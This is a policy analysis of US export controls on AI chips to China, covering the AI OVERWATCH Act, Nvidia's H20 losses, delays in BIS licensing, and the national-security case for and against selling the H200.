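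In response, Mast and six other Republicans introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 18 December 2025. The bill as introduced would require BIS to send two congressional committees each application it intended to approve for China or another "country of concern". BIS would then have to wait at least 30 days, during which Congress could prohibit the sale by joint resolution.

Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would apply to any processor at least as capable as the H20. One of its criteria is memory bandwidth, and it would cover any data-centre chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, far less than the H20 has.

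FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this procedure with the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The vote would be a weak check, because a joint resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and Congress did not override the vetoes. A president could likewise veto a resolution against chip sales to China.

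Congress would also have to act quickly. The original bill gave disapproval resolutions priority in both chambers, but Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the annual defence bill in June, leaves this out. The amendment extends the waiting period to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes its summer break. It also limits what a resolution may reveal about an application to the type and quantity of chips and the end user, which is close to the line between public and confidential information suggested above.

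The certifications the bill requires could block more sales than the vote. Before approving a licence, officials would have to certify that enforceable safeguards ensured the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. They would probably struggle to certify this for Alibaba or Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. The June version would also require them to certify that the sale would not harm American national security or technological leadership.

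Both versions would also cancel existing licences to sell covered chips to Chinese companies. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy on AI chips and competition with China. Neither version sets a deadline for the strategy, so the department could prolong the freeze by delaying the strategy.

The June version adds a requirement that officials refuse every licence for the most powerful chips, those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which is also the limit BIS uses for case-by-case review. Officials would also have to refuse licences for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceed much lower thresholds, starting at a TPP of 4,800 for chips of any density. The H200 would remain eligible for a licence, but a newly designed chip with the same performance would not.

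### Objections and the bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. Sacks shared a post that said the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, and commented "Correct". Mast replied that he was building on Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips, and told the committee that his revised text drew on technical advice from the administration.

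Sacks's objection seems strongest against the parts of the bill that leave the President no choice. The June version contains no presidential waiver for the freeze or for the prohibition on the most powerful chips, so a president could not offer those sales in negotiations with Beijing. The objection is weaker against congressional review, because the President could veto a resolution.

Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, told the committee that Congress is "not a good regulator" and that a review at the end of the application process could hold up production. He suggested moving the review to the beginning. That would give manufacturers an earlier answer, but Congress would have to judge the sale before the departments had finished examining the buyer or settled the conditions.

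Meeks preferred a simpler approach. His bill, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would prohibit sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200, to countries of concern. He still praised Mast's bill as a bipartisan compromise and said that its upper tier would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least two years.

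A Senate version followed on 30 April 2026. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. By July, there was a move to add the act to the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Success was not guaranteed, because negotiators had removed another chip measure, which Nvidia opposed, from the previous year's defence bill.

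Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December. Faisal (2026) describes him in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Faisal says the package would block chips of Blackwell's class for at least 18 months, less than the two years Meeks had expected, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

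The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, included all three acts (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that same week, but the AI OVERWATCH Act was not yet law. Including the act in the defence bill makes it harder to veto, because Trump would have to reject the whole package, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the act becomes law, a later resolution against a single licence would not have this protection from a veto.

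## How a licence requirement stops sales without a refusal

Officials seldom refuse export licences. In the 2023 fiscal year BIS denied only 2% of 37,943 applications, according to Maritime Professional's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). BIS neither approved nor denied the other 13%, nearly 5,000 applications, and probably returned most of them without action. These figures cover all controlled goods and all destinations, and the refusal rate for AI chips bound for China may have been much higher. But an exporter can lose a sale long before officials decide on the licence, because it often has to pay for production before they do.

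Sales of AI chips are especially vulnerable to a licence requirement because the chips can take a year to make and lose value quickly. By August 2025 Nvidia was releasing new products every year, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which is titled by fiscal year. A chip ordered today may therefore reach the customer just as a better one goes on sale.

### A simple model of the decision to produce

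The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A company designs a chip for China that costs c to make and sells for s. It must order production before it knows whether it will get a licence, and without a licence the chip is worthless. If the chance of approval is p, the company earns p × s per chip on average, so production pays only if

p × s > c, or p > c/s

Suppose the chip costs $4,000 and sells for $10,000. The company then needs a chance of approval above 40% to expect a profit. At 50% it gains $1,000 per chip on average, and at 30% it loses $1,000. A company that puts the chance at 30% will not make the chip and has no reason to apply for a licence, so officials never have to refuse one.

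The risk is smaller if the company can sell unlicensed chips elsewhere for a resale value r. The condition becomes

p > (c − r) / (s − r)

If the company can sell the chip elsewhere for $2,000, the necessary chance of getting a licence falls from 40% to 25%. But a chip weakened to meet the American rules for China is hard to sell elsewhere, because other customers can buy the full version.

Delay, by contrast, raises the chance of approval the company needs to justify making the chips. If finished chips sit in a warehouse until their price drops to $7,000, that chance is 57%. At $4,000, production does not pay even if approval is certain.

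| Case | Price when sold | Resale value | Chance of approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt decision, no resale | $10,000 | $0 | 40% |
| Prompt decision, some resale | $10,000 | $2,000 | 25% |
| Late decision, no resale | $7,000 | $0 | 57% |
| Late decision, some resale | $7,000 | $1,400 | 46% |

The company could avoid the gamble by getting the licence before ordering production, but the customer would then have to wait another year. If the price fell to $6,000 by then, the company would make $2,000 on each chip instead of $6,000, but it would lose nothing if officials refused. With these numbers, waiting for the licence is the better choice whenever the chance of approval is below 50%. It also works only if the customer is willing to wait and the government doesn't change the rules again before the chips are ready.

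The chance of approval an exporter needs depends heavily on its profit margin. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin in the quarter to April 2025 was 71.3%, excluding a charge for unsold H20s, so its products cost on average about 29 cents for each dollar of sales. A company with that margin needs only a 29% chance of approval to expect to break even, while a manufacturer with a gross margin of 20% would need an 80% chance. A licence requirement should therefore drive out low-margin exporters first, while a company as profitable as Nvidia can keep trying even when approval is fairly unlikely.

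The model probably understates the deterrent, because it assumes that a company cares only about its average result. A company with billions of dollars depending on one government decision would want better odds than c/s. It also has to guess the odds, since licence records are confidential and the review policy can change while the chips are in production.

### The letters of August 2022

The controls on AI chips began with "is informed" letters. Such a letter specifies which items or activities need a licence and which review policy officials will apply, as the law firm Venable (2024) explains. A recipient that goes ahead without a licence breaks the export regulations, just as it would by ignoring a published rule.

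The government's letter to Nvidia covered the A100 and H100, any system containing them (including Nvidia's DGX servers), and the technology needed to support or develop them, according to the filing that WorldECR reproduces. The government's stated reason was the risk of military use in China and Russia, although Nvidia said it sold nothing to customers in Russia. Because some of the work on the H100 took place in China, Nvidia warned that it might not finish the chip on time and might have to move operations out of the country. It later moved some of them, including testing and distribution, NBC Miami reported.

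Within days of receiving the letter, Nvidia estimated that $400 million of sales were at risk and treated delay as a separate danger from refusal. It said it could lose the sales if customers did not want its alternative products, if officials denied licences to important customers, or if officials did not grant licences "in a timely manner".

AMD received similar instructions but had less to lose. The new licence requirement stopped AMD's shipments of the MI250, its top AI chip, but the company believed the older MI100 was unaffected and did not expect a material effect on its business, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022).

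The letters let the government act about six weeks before its general rule was ready. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that rule in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which described it as building partly on "company-specific actions". Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that a year later a trade lawyer told a defence conference that BIS was increasingly using such letters before issuing rules on emerging technologies.

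For a manufacturer, the main problem with these letters is that they can apply to chips already in production. A company may have ordered the chips when it needed no licence (p = 1 in the model) and have no chance to reconsider when p suddenly falls. This happened to Nvidia on a much larger scale in 2025.

### The H20 halt

By April 2025 Nvidia had been selling the H20 for more than a year. On 9 April the government told the company it now needed a licence to export the chip to China, or to any company headquartered there. The government's reason, as Nvidia (2025) reported in a securities filing, was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

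Nvidia made the letter public on 15 April and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves. It was unclear whether the government would grant any licences, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity.

The actual charge was $4.5 billion, as Nvidia (2025) announced with its results on 28 May. Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, explained during Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had reused some materials. She also said that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, and that the H20 had no market outside China.

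| H20 sales and losses, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales in the quarter to 27 April, all before the letter | $4.6 billion |
| Further sales that Nvidia could not ship that quarter | $2.5 billion |
| Charge announced in April | Up to $5.5 billion |
| Charge booked in May | $4.5 billion |
| Revenue Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter | About $8 billion |
| H20s later sold to a customer outside China | About $650 million |

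Nvidia put its lost revenue over the two quarters at about $10.5 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion charge would count many of the same chips twice, because the charge was the cost of goods that Nvidia had meant to sell for that revenue. The $8 billion included in the total is Nvidia's own estimate of orders it would have received, which outsiders cannot check.

The chips had little resale value. An analyst quoted by Mobile World Live in April thought Nvidia would struggle to sell such a weak chip in other markets. Nvidia did sell $650 million worth to one unrestricted customer, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge. That revenue was about 6% of what it had lost.

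The same change applied to AMD's MI308, another data-centre chip sold in China. AMD took about $800 million in charges in the quarter to June and reported an operating loss of $134 million (AMD, 2025). Without the charges, it would have made an operating profit of more than $650 million. It left Chinese sales of the MI308 out of its next forecast because officials were still reviewing its licence applications.

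On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20 and that it hoped to start deliveries soon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials confirmed that they would allow the sales. At the end of the month, Maritime Professional reported that BIS had still not issued any licences. According to *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025), licences began to arrive in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government a share of the revenue.

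Nvidia (2025) recorded no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July. The company faced neither a licence refusal nor a permanent ban, and for the last two weeks of the quarter it had a public promise of approval.

### The backlog of 2025

Nvidia's applications were part of a much larger backlog. Maritime Professional reported that thousands of applications, for destinations around the world, were stalled in the summer of 2025, and quoted an American official who called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Companies were waiting to export chipmaking equipment worth billions of dollars to China, and radars and sonar to Latin America.

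The officials and other insiders who gave that account blamed turmoil at BIS. Experienced staff had resigned or taken buyouts, and important posts were empty. Jeffrey Kessler, who had taken charge of the bureau in March, had told staff to limit contact with companies, and staff struggled to get his office's approval to attend meetings with other agencies. BIS lost about a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of its cases also became more complicated. Licences for chips bound for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, came with matching investments in the United States, which officials had to negotiate individually.

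Other causes were older. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that, according to Congress's audit office, BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016. Since then the bureau had taken on new controls on China and Russia and the licensing of some firearms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disputes that it was slow. In its annual report for 2025, it says it processed about 30,500 applications that year in an average of 62 days, well under the 90-day limit, despite a 43-day government shutdown. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023 and 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before the departures and disputes of 2025. But BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, and the average leaves out every application that was still waiting.

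Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS, a Washington research institute, surveyed 31 exporters, mostly large semiconductor companies, in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who gave a figure, 56% said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. The median was 210 days for companies with China as a main market and 135 for the others, of which there were only seven. CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, and that it distributed the survey through industry associations with an interest in the result.

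Several respondents said that applications for China seemed stuck at the last stage, waiting for policy guidance from the bureau's leaders. CSIS concludes that the problems are mainly administrative and recommends more staff and better communication. Those measures would help with routine cases, but if the bureau's leaders are deliberately holding back applications for China, more licensing officers would only get those applications to the last stage sooner.

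Officials may also have delayed the H20 licences while they waited for a deal on the payment. The government promised the licences in July and issued the first ones after it had agreed on the payment. An exporter usually can't tell whether a lack of staff, a policy decision or a negotiation is holding up its application, so it has little basis for estimating how long the delay will last or how likely approval is.

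### How buyers respond

A Chinese company building a data centre has to think about chips for later expansion as well as its first order. Suppose it expects to buy from the same supplier for four years and puts the chance that a new letter from the US government will cut off supply at 20% a year. The chance of four years without an interruption is then only 41%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a buyer might accept a slower chip from a supplier that Washington cannot stop, even when the American one is available.

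If the American supplier gets a licence after a buyer has paid to redesign its systems around another maker's chips, the supplier has to offer enough to justify the cost of switching back.

Surveys of American exporters support this account. In the CSIS survey, 62% of respondents said delays had damaged their relationships with customers, and some said customers were looking for suppliers outside the American licensing system. Some exporters had given up on certain sales because they could not predict when a licence would come. One in five was restructuring its business to avoid products under certain export classifications.

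Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports similar findings for the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. Of the companies that answered a question on the effects of delay, 73% had lost sales to Chinese competitors. This figure and the other percentages on lost sales are all multiples of one eleventh, so they may come from as few as eleven companies.

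Both surveys also asked sellers about their customers, and many of the sellers want looser controls. Nvidia and AMD applied for licences to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese customers, which suggests that many buyers still wanted American chips in 2026. Some may have been preparing to use Chinese suppliers while still buying from Nvidia when they could. The Chinese government also pressed companies not to buy the H20, which makes it even harder to know how many changed suppliers because of American licensing.

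### Is a licence requirement milder than a ban?

Defenders of licensing can reply that it is still better for exporters than a ban, because it keeps sales possible and officials can relax it quickly. The permissions Nvidia received within a week of the 2022 letter are good evidence for this. A ban with no exceptions might have delayed the H100, which Nvidia planned to sell worldwide.

But the permissions, which were due to expire in March and September 2023, did not help sales to Chinese companies and did little to reassure investors, according to BNN Bloomberg. Nvidia's shares had their biggest intraday fall since March 2020.

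The H20 is a harder test because the government promised licences 96 days after its letter, which is fast for a change in national security policy. Under a ban, Nvidia might have had no application to revive. The $4.5 billion charge came mostly from the lack of notice, and an immediate ban would have left Nvidia with the same unsold chips, so the charge does not count against licensing in particular.

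The relaxation came too late for the quarter in which Nvidia had expected to lose $8 billion of sales. Nvidia then earned only about $60 million under the new licences. Licensing was only part of the reason, because Beijing was also discouraging purchases by then.

A late licence is most useful for chips that already exist. The company has paid to make them, so it gains from selling them at almost any price. To start making more, it again needs a chance of approval above c/s, and it must believe the policy will last until the chips are ready. With a 12-month production time, chips ordered in August 2025 would have reached customers in August 2026.

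A ban announced well in advance would in some respects cost exporters less than a licence requirement, because they could use their factory capacity for other products and stop spending money on the Chinese market. Exporters hoping for a licence may instead keep stock and pay for advice. In the CSIS survey, 42% of respondents reported costs from holding inventory because of licensing delays, and 35% reported legal and consulting fees.

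Officials can lift a licence requirement quickly, but they can reimpose it just as quickly, which makes the reversal less valuable to exporters and their customers. At the end of August 2025 some of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, and Kress said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. Nvidia still left those sales out of its forecast.

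## The national-security case for the controls, and the case against

In 2022 American officials argued that national security required withholding advanced AI chips from China, but by January 2026 officials were arguing that selling some of them served national security better.

### The official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first general rule, issued in October 2022, mainly by China's military uses of advanced computing. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming. Supercomputers also improved the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Such calculations let weapons designers study a nuclear explosion without setting one off. BIS also wrote that China was using AI to track its citizens "without regard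 for basic human rights", and it cited human rights again as a ground for the presumption of denial.

BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, had weakened controls based on the buyer's purpose. It made this argument about chipmaking, where a supplier may be unable to tell which products will end up in weapons. The same reasoning applies to finished chips, since a university or technology company that buys them openly may also work for the military. This helps to explain why BIS did not limit the licence requirement to military buyers, and why it presumed denial even for Chinese buyers with no known military work.

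A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security put more weight on AI models. It argued that the most advanced models could help China design weapons of mass destruction, recognise targets automatically and mount cyberattacks, and that China aimed to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. But the bureau also wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership, which Congress had called essential to national security in the Export Control Reform Act. Officials who later wanted to loosen the controls could cite the same principle.

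Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a broader aim (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Under the sliding scale, a chip became safe to sell once much better ones had replaced it, whereas under Sullivan's standard a sale that helps a competitor catch up is a problem however old the chip is.

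### Three aims that require different rules

These statements combine three aims: keeping chips from the Chinese military, slowing Chinese AI as a whole, and preserving the market power of American technology companies. Officials would decide differently on an application to sell older chips to a Chinese hospital depending on which one of these aims they pursued.

| Aim | Decision on the hospital's chips | Evidence that would support the policy |
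|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from the military | Approve, if officials can verify the buyer and the use | Military units use American chips and struggle to replace them |
| Slow Chinese AI as a whole | Refuse, because the chips add to China's total computing power | Chinese developers lack computing power, and the military benefits from their work |
| Preserve American market power | Approve, to keep the customer | Chinese buyers stay with American chips when they have a choice |

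Keeping chips from the military is the easiest aim to defend, but it is very hard to achieve by licensing individual buyers, because a military project may need only a handful of chips. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked suppliers for sixteen H100s. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 879,000 AI chips approved for China reached the military, it would have about 88, enough to fill five requests of that size.

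A policy of slowing all Chinese AI does not require tracking every chip. But it harms many buyers with no military connection, and it helps American security only if the Chinese military would have gained from those buyers' work. Preserving market power is an ordinary commercial aim unless officials can explain how it makes the United States safer.

### The evidence for military use

The best public evidence comes from the PLA's own purchasing documents. The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, partly to attract commercial companies that have not worked for it before. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. These include requests for systems to help commanders choose targets, to detect American ships and submarines, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once.

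These requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but most had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system. The collection also leaves out classified documents, so it may miss the most important projects.

Other records list specific chips. McFaul and Bresnick, both of CSET, refer to hundreds of requests made between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. The laboratory that wanted the sixteen H100s planned to use them for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which can help predict how an object will appear to radar and heat sensors. Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with H20s to run simulations.

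WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 specify a chip model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70 and the H100 in 58. The buyers include cyber units, one of which wanted its servers to run a widely used password-cracking program.

A procurement record may be only a request for chips, although the title of WireScreen's announcement implies that the PLA got them. WireScreen itself reports failed tenders and supplier shortages. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same records more cautiously, saying that the PLA "sought" the chips. Some of the A100 records may also date from before October 2022, when the chip was still legal to sell. Reuters reviewed hundreds of military research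 papers, patents and tenders but could not determine whether the Nvidia chips mentioned in them had been stockpiled before the restrictions.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that the Chinese military did not need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. McFaul and Bresnick found some support for this, since many of the PLA's requests require domestic technology. But WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia processors inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic. Huang was probably right that the PLA would prefer Chinese chips, but the records are hard to reconcile with his claim that it does not need American ones.

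#### Military use of civilian models

The PLA can also benefit from American chips used by civilian companies. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, including one to command a group of unmanned vehicles and another to practise cyberattacks. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's leading civilian developers will also hold back the military, because those developers make the country's best models.

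This is the strongest argument for controls that cover civilian buyers, but it depends on how much the military gains from having the best model. An older model may be good enough for translating documents or sorting reports. Many developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and chip controls can only delay or weaken future models, not withdraw those the PLA already has. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents do not show how extensively the PLA uses American chips, or support comprehensive claims about its adoption of AI.

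#### Universities and listed companies

Many of the buyers that critics worry about are civilian institutions with military connections. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reports in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months. Its examples include equipment for medical AI at Peking University and a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for chips to control a container terminal remotely. The maritime university has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder that also makes warships.

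In a fuller report that September, C4ADS (2026) wrote that most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, and that its count almost certainly understated the total. But a buyer's ties do not show how it uses a particular chip. Chips used to run a container terminal, for example, have an ordinary civilian use unless someone moves them or also uses them for another purpose.

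Other universities have closer ties to the PLA. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least seven universities that work directly with the PLA had sought access to the H200, including Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, both on the Entity List. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of the Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids to supply Entity List organisations with military ties, although the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

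The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which includes Alibaba and Tencent. Under the 2021 law that created the list, a company can qualify if the military owns or controls it, or if it contributes to the defence industry through military-civil fusion. Research partnerships with China's industry ministry can count as a contribution. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases and does not prohibit American companies from selling to listed companies, some of which have received licences for AI chips. A listing is therefore evidence that the Pentagon sees a connection with the defence industry, but not that the company has used American chips for military purposes.

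Together, the records establish that Chinese military units want American chips and use Chinese models trained on them. They contain little evidence about how many chips the military has, and almost none about how much weaker it would be without them.

### The argument for selling older chips

In 2025 Nvidia and some members of the Trump administration argued against the controls on security grounds. If the United States withheld its chips, they said, Chinese developers would buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers, whose products would improve with the extra revenue and experience. Selling older American chips would keep Chinese programmers writing software for Nvidia's products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Sacks, the White House adviser, saw sales of less advanced chips as a way to take customers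 from Huawei.

Officials adopted this reasoning when they relaxed the policy on the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). President Trump's reasons were more directly economic. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

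Huang also argued that revenue from China would help pay for American research. He told investors in August 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it could offer competitive products. Sales on that scale would have contributed a lot. But the licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so losing those sales would hardly have forced it to cut research.

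It matters more whether American sales displace Chinese chips or add to them. If Huawei has unsold chips, each H200 that Alibaba buys may replace a Huawei order. But if Huawei can already sell everything it makes, because it lacks the factory capacity to make more, the H200s give China extra computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The dependence argument is therefore stronger when Chinese chips are plentiful and weaker when the controls on chipmaking equipment succeed in limiting their supply.

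China's dependence on American chips also has to last long enough to be useful to Washington. It gives Washington leverage only if the supply might one day be cut off, but after the H20 halt that risk also gave Chinese buyers a reason to find another supplier. A Chinese company might reasonably buy H200s for its immediate needs while moving its software to Huawei's chips, in which case China would benefit from the sale without becoming dependent on American suppliers.

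### The critics' reply

Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, rejects the idea that China would let itself become dependent on American chips. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* reports that he told a hearing in January 2026 that China buys a chip to copy it, to put a Chinese company ahead of an American one, or to strengthen its military. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the same hearing that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. He thought a ban on military use would be very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce.

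Beijing's behaviour gave the critics some support. Nextgov cited a Reuters report that Chinese officials had told technology companies not to buy the H200 unless they had to. By the time BIS published the new policy, Sacks himself had said that China was rejecting the chip and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If the Chinese government wants its companies to use Chinese chips and can enforce that preference, offering them American chips will not make them dependent on them, though it might still tempt companies short of computing power.

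The Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race* reports that Mast has compared advanced chips with fighter jets and tanks, which he would not sell to China either. The comparison supports the principle that a seller should consider how a product could change the military balance, but it is weaker as a description of chips, which have civilian uses, such as in hospitals, that tanks do not. In March 2026 Mast called it "nonsensical" to give China "any capability, inroad, or advantage" in AI, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Yet his AI OVERWATCH Act would leave the H200 eligible for a licence, and at the January hearing he defended the new rule by pointing to its ban on military users.

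In April 2026 Mast and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, attended a classified briefing on the controls by the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State and Energy departments. In a statement published by the committee afterwards, they said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had "strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race". They called for an end to China's access to American and allied technology.

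The statement is more credible because the two chairmen had seen intelligence that outside researchers have not, and because they were contradicting the policy of a president from their own party. But they gave no figures, and the conclusion was their own. The public cannot tell whether the agencies agreed with it, or whether the briefing covered the narrower question of what would happen if China could buy H200s.

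### Can one rationale support both policies?

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security justified its new policy by saying that America needed to maintain its "technological superiority" and its leadership in AI. Biden's officials had also wanted to preserve American leadership. The 2022 and 2026 policies could therefore be two ways of pursuing the same goal under different conditions, as Kessler implied when he said that controls should evolve with technology.

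The goal of keeping chips from the military does not easily fit both BIS's 2022 policy and its 2026 policy. In 2022 BIS presumed that it should refuse licenses even for sales to civilian buyers, and it warned that military-civil fusion made end uses hard to identify. In 2026 it would accept an exporter's certification that a sale complied with the rules on military users, backed by checks on the buyer. The two policies would be consistent if China had abandoned fusion or if officials had become much better at tracing chips, but BIS claimed neither when it explained the new rule.

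A fixed relative lead better explains the decisions of 2022 and 2026. When BIS issued the first rule, the A100 had 32% of the TPP of the H100, Nvidia's newest chip. In January 2026 the H200 had 28% of the TPP of the B300. A government that allowed only chips with less than 30% of the best chip's performance would have stopped the A100 in 2022 and permitted the H200 in 2026. But this is the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, and it does not explain the decision on the H20. The government stopped sales of that chip in April 2025, though it had only 15% of the H100's TPP. Nine months later it opened the way for the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 and 20% more memory bandwidth.

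The best argument that US policy has been consistent is that Chinese chips have improved. In 2022 Chinese companies had few good substitutes for Nvidia's products, so refusing licenses hurt them badly and cost the United States little future business. As Chinese chips improve, refusing licenses does less to slow Chinese AI and more to help Huawei. A government with the same goal throughout might therefore refuse at first and sell later. But it would base its limits on what Chinese companies can make. BIS gave no estimate of that in its explanation, and it set the TPP limit just above an existing AMD chip.

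The conditions in the 2026 rule also seem to combine the older aim of slowing China with the newer, conflicting aim of keeping it as a customer. Exporters may send China no more than half as many units of a product as they ship to customers in the United States. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. A cap makes sense for that purpose, but it limits how many Chinese developers can come to depend on American chips.

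The goal of American leadership is broad enough to justify either selling chips to China or refusing to. To choose between the two policies, officials have to judge how quickly Chinese chips are improving and how much China's military gains from civilian AI. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2026 rule contains such a judgement in a form that outsiders could test.

### The objection that the aim is containment

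The Chinese government argues that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's economy. Lamb (2022), in an opinion column for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, attributed this strategy to a Cold War mentality. *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by the American law firm Covington, used similar language without the criticism, calling the rules part of a new approach to "technology containment".

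Sullivan's September speech gives this objection some support. He described America's technological edge as both a domestic and a national security issue, and export controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries". In April 2023 he denied the charge, saying that the measures were narrowly focused and not the "technology blockade" that Beijing described.

Containment is a more plausible explanation for the controls than ordinary protectionism, because governments usually protect their own companies' sales, and these rules cost Nvidia billions of dollars. A policy of slowing Chinese AI as a whole also slows Chinese medicine, logistics and science, whatever its purpose, because they all use the same chips. American officials can reply that they have no practical way to separate the military benefits from the civilian ones. That may be true, but officials who argue this concede that the controls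 are meant to restrain more than the military.

### The dispute in trade law

China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022, in complaint DS615. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers export licences, forbids members to restrict exports to one another except through duties, taxes or other charges. A government can break this rule by delaying licences, even if it refuses none. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had restricted semiconductor exports, in part by taking up to three months to issue licences.

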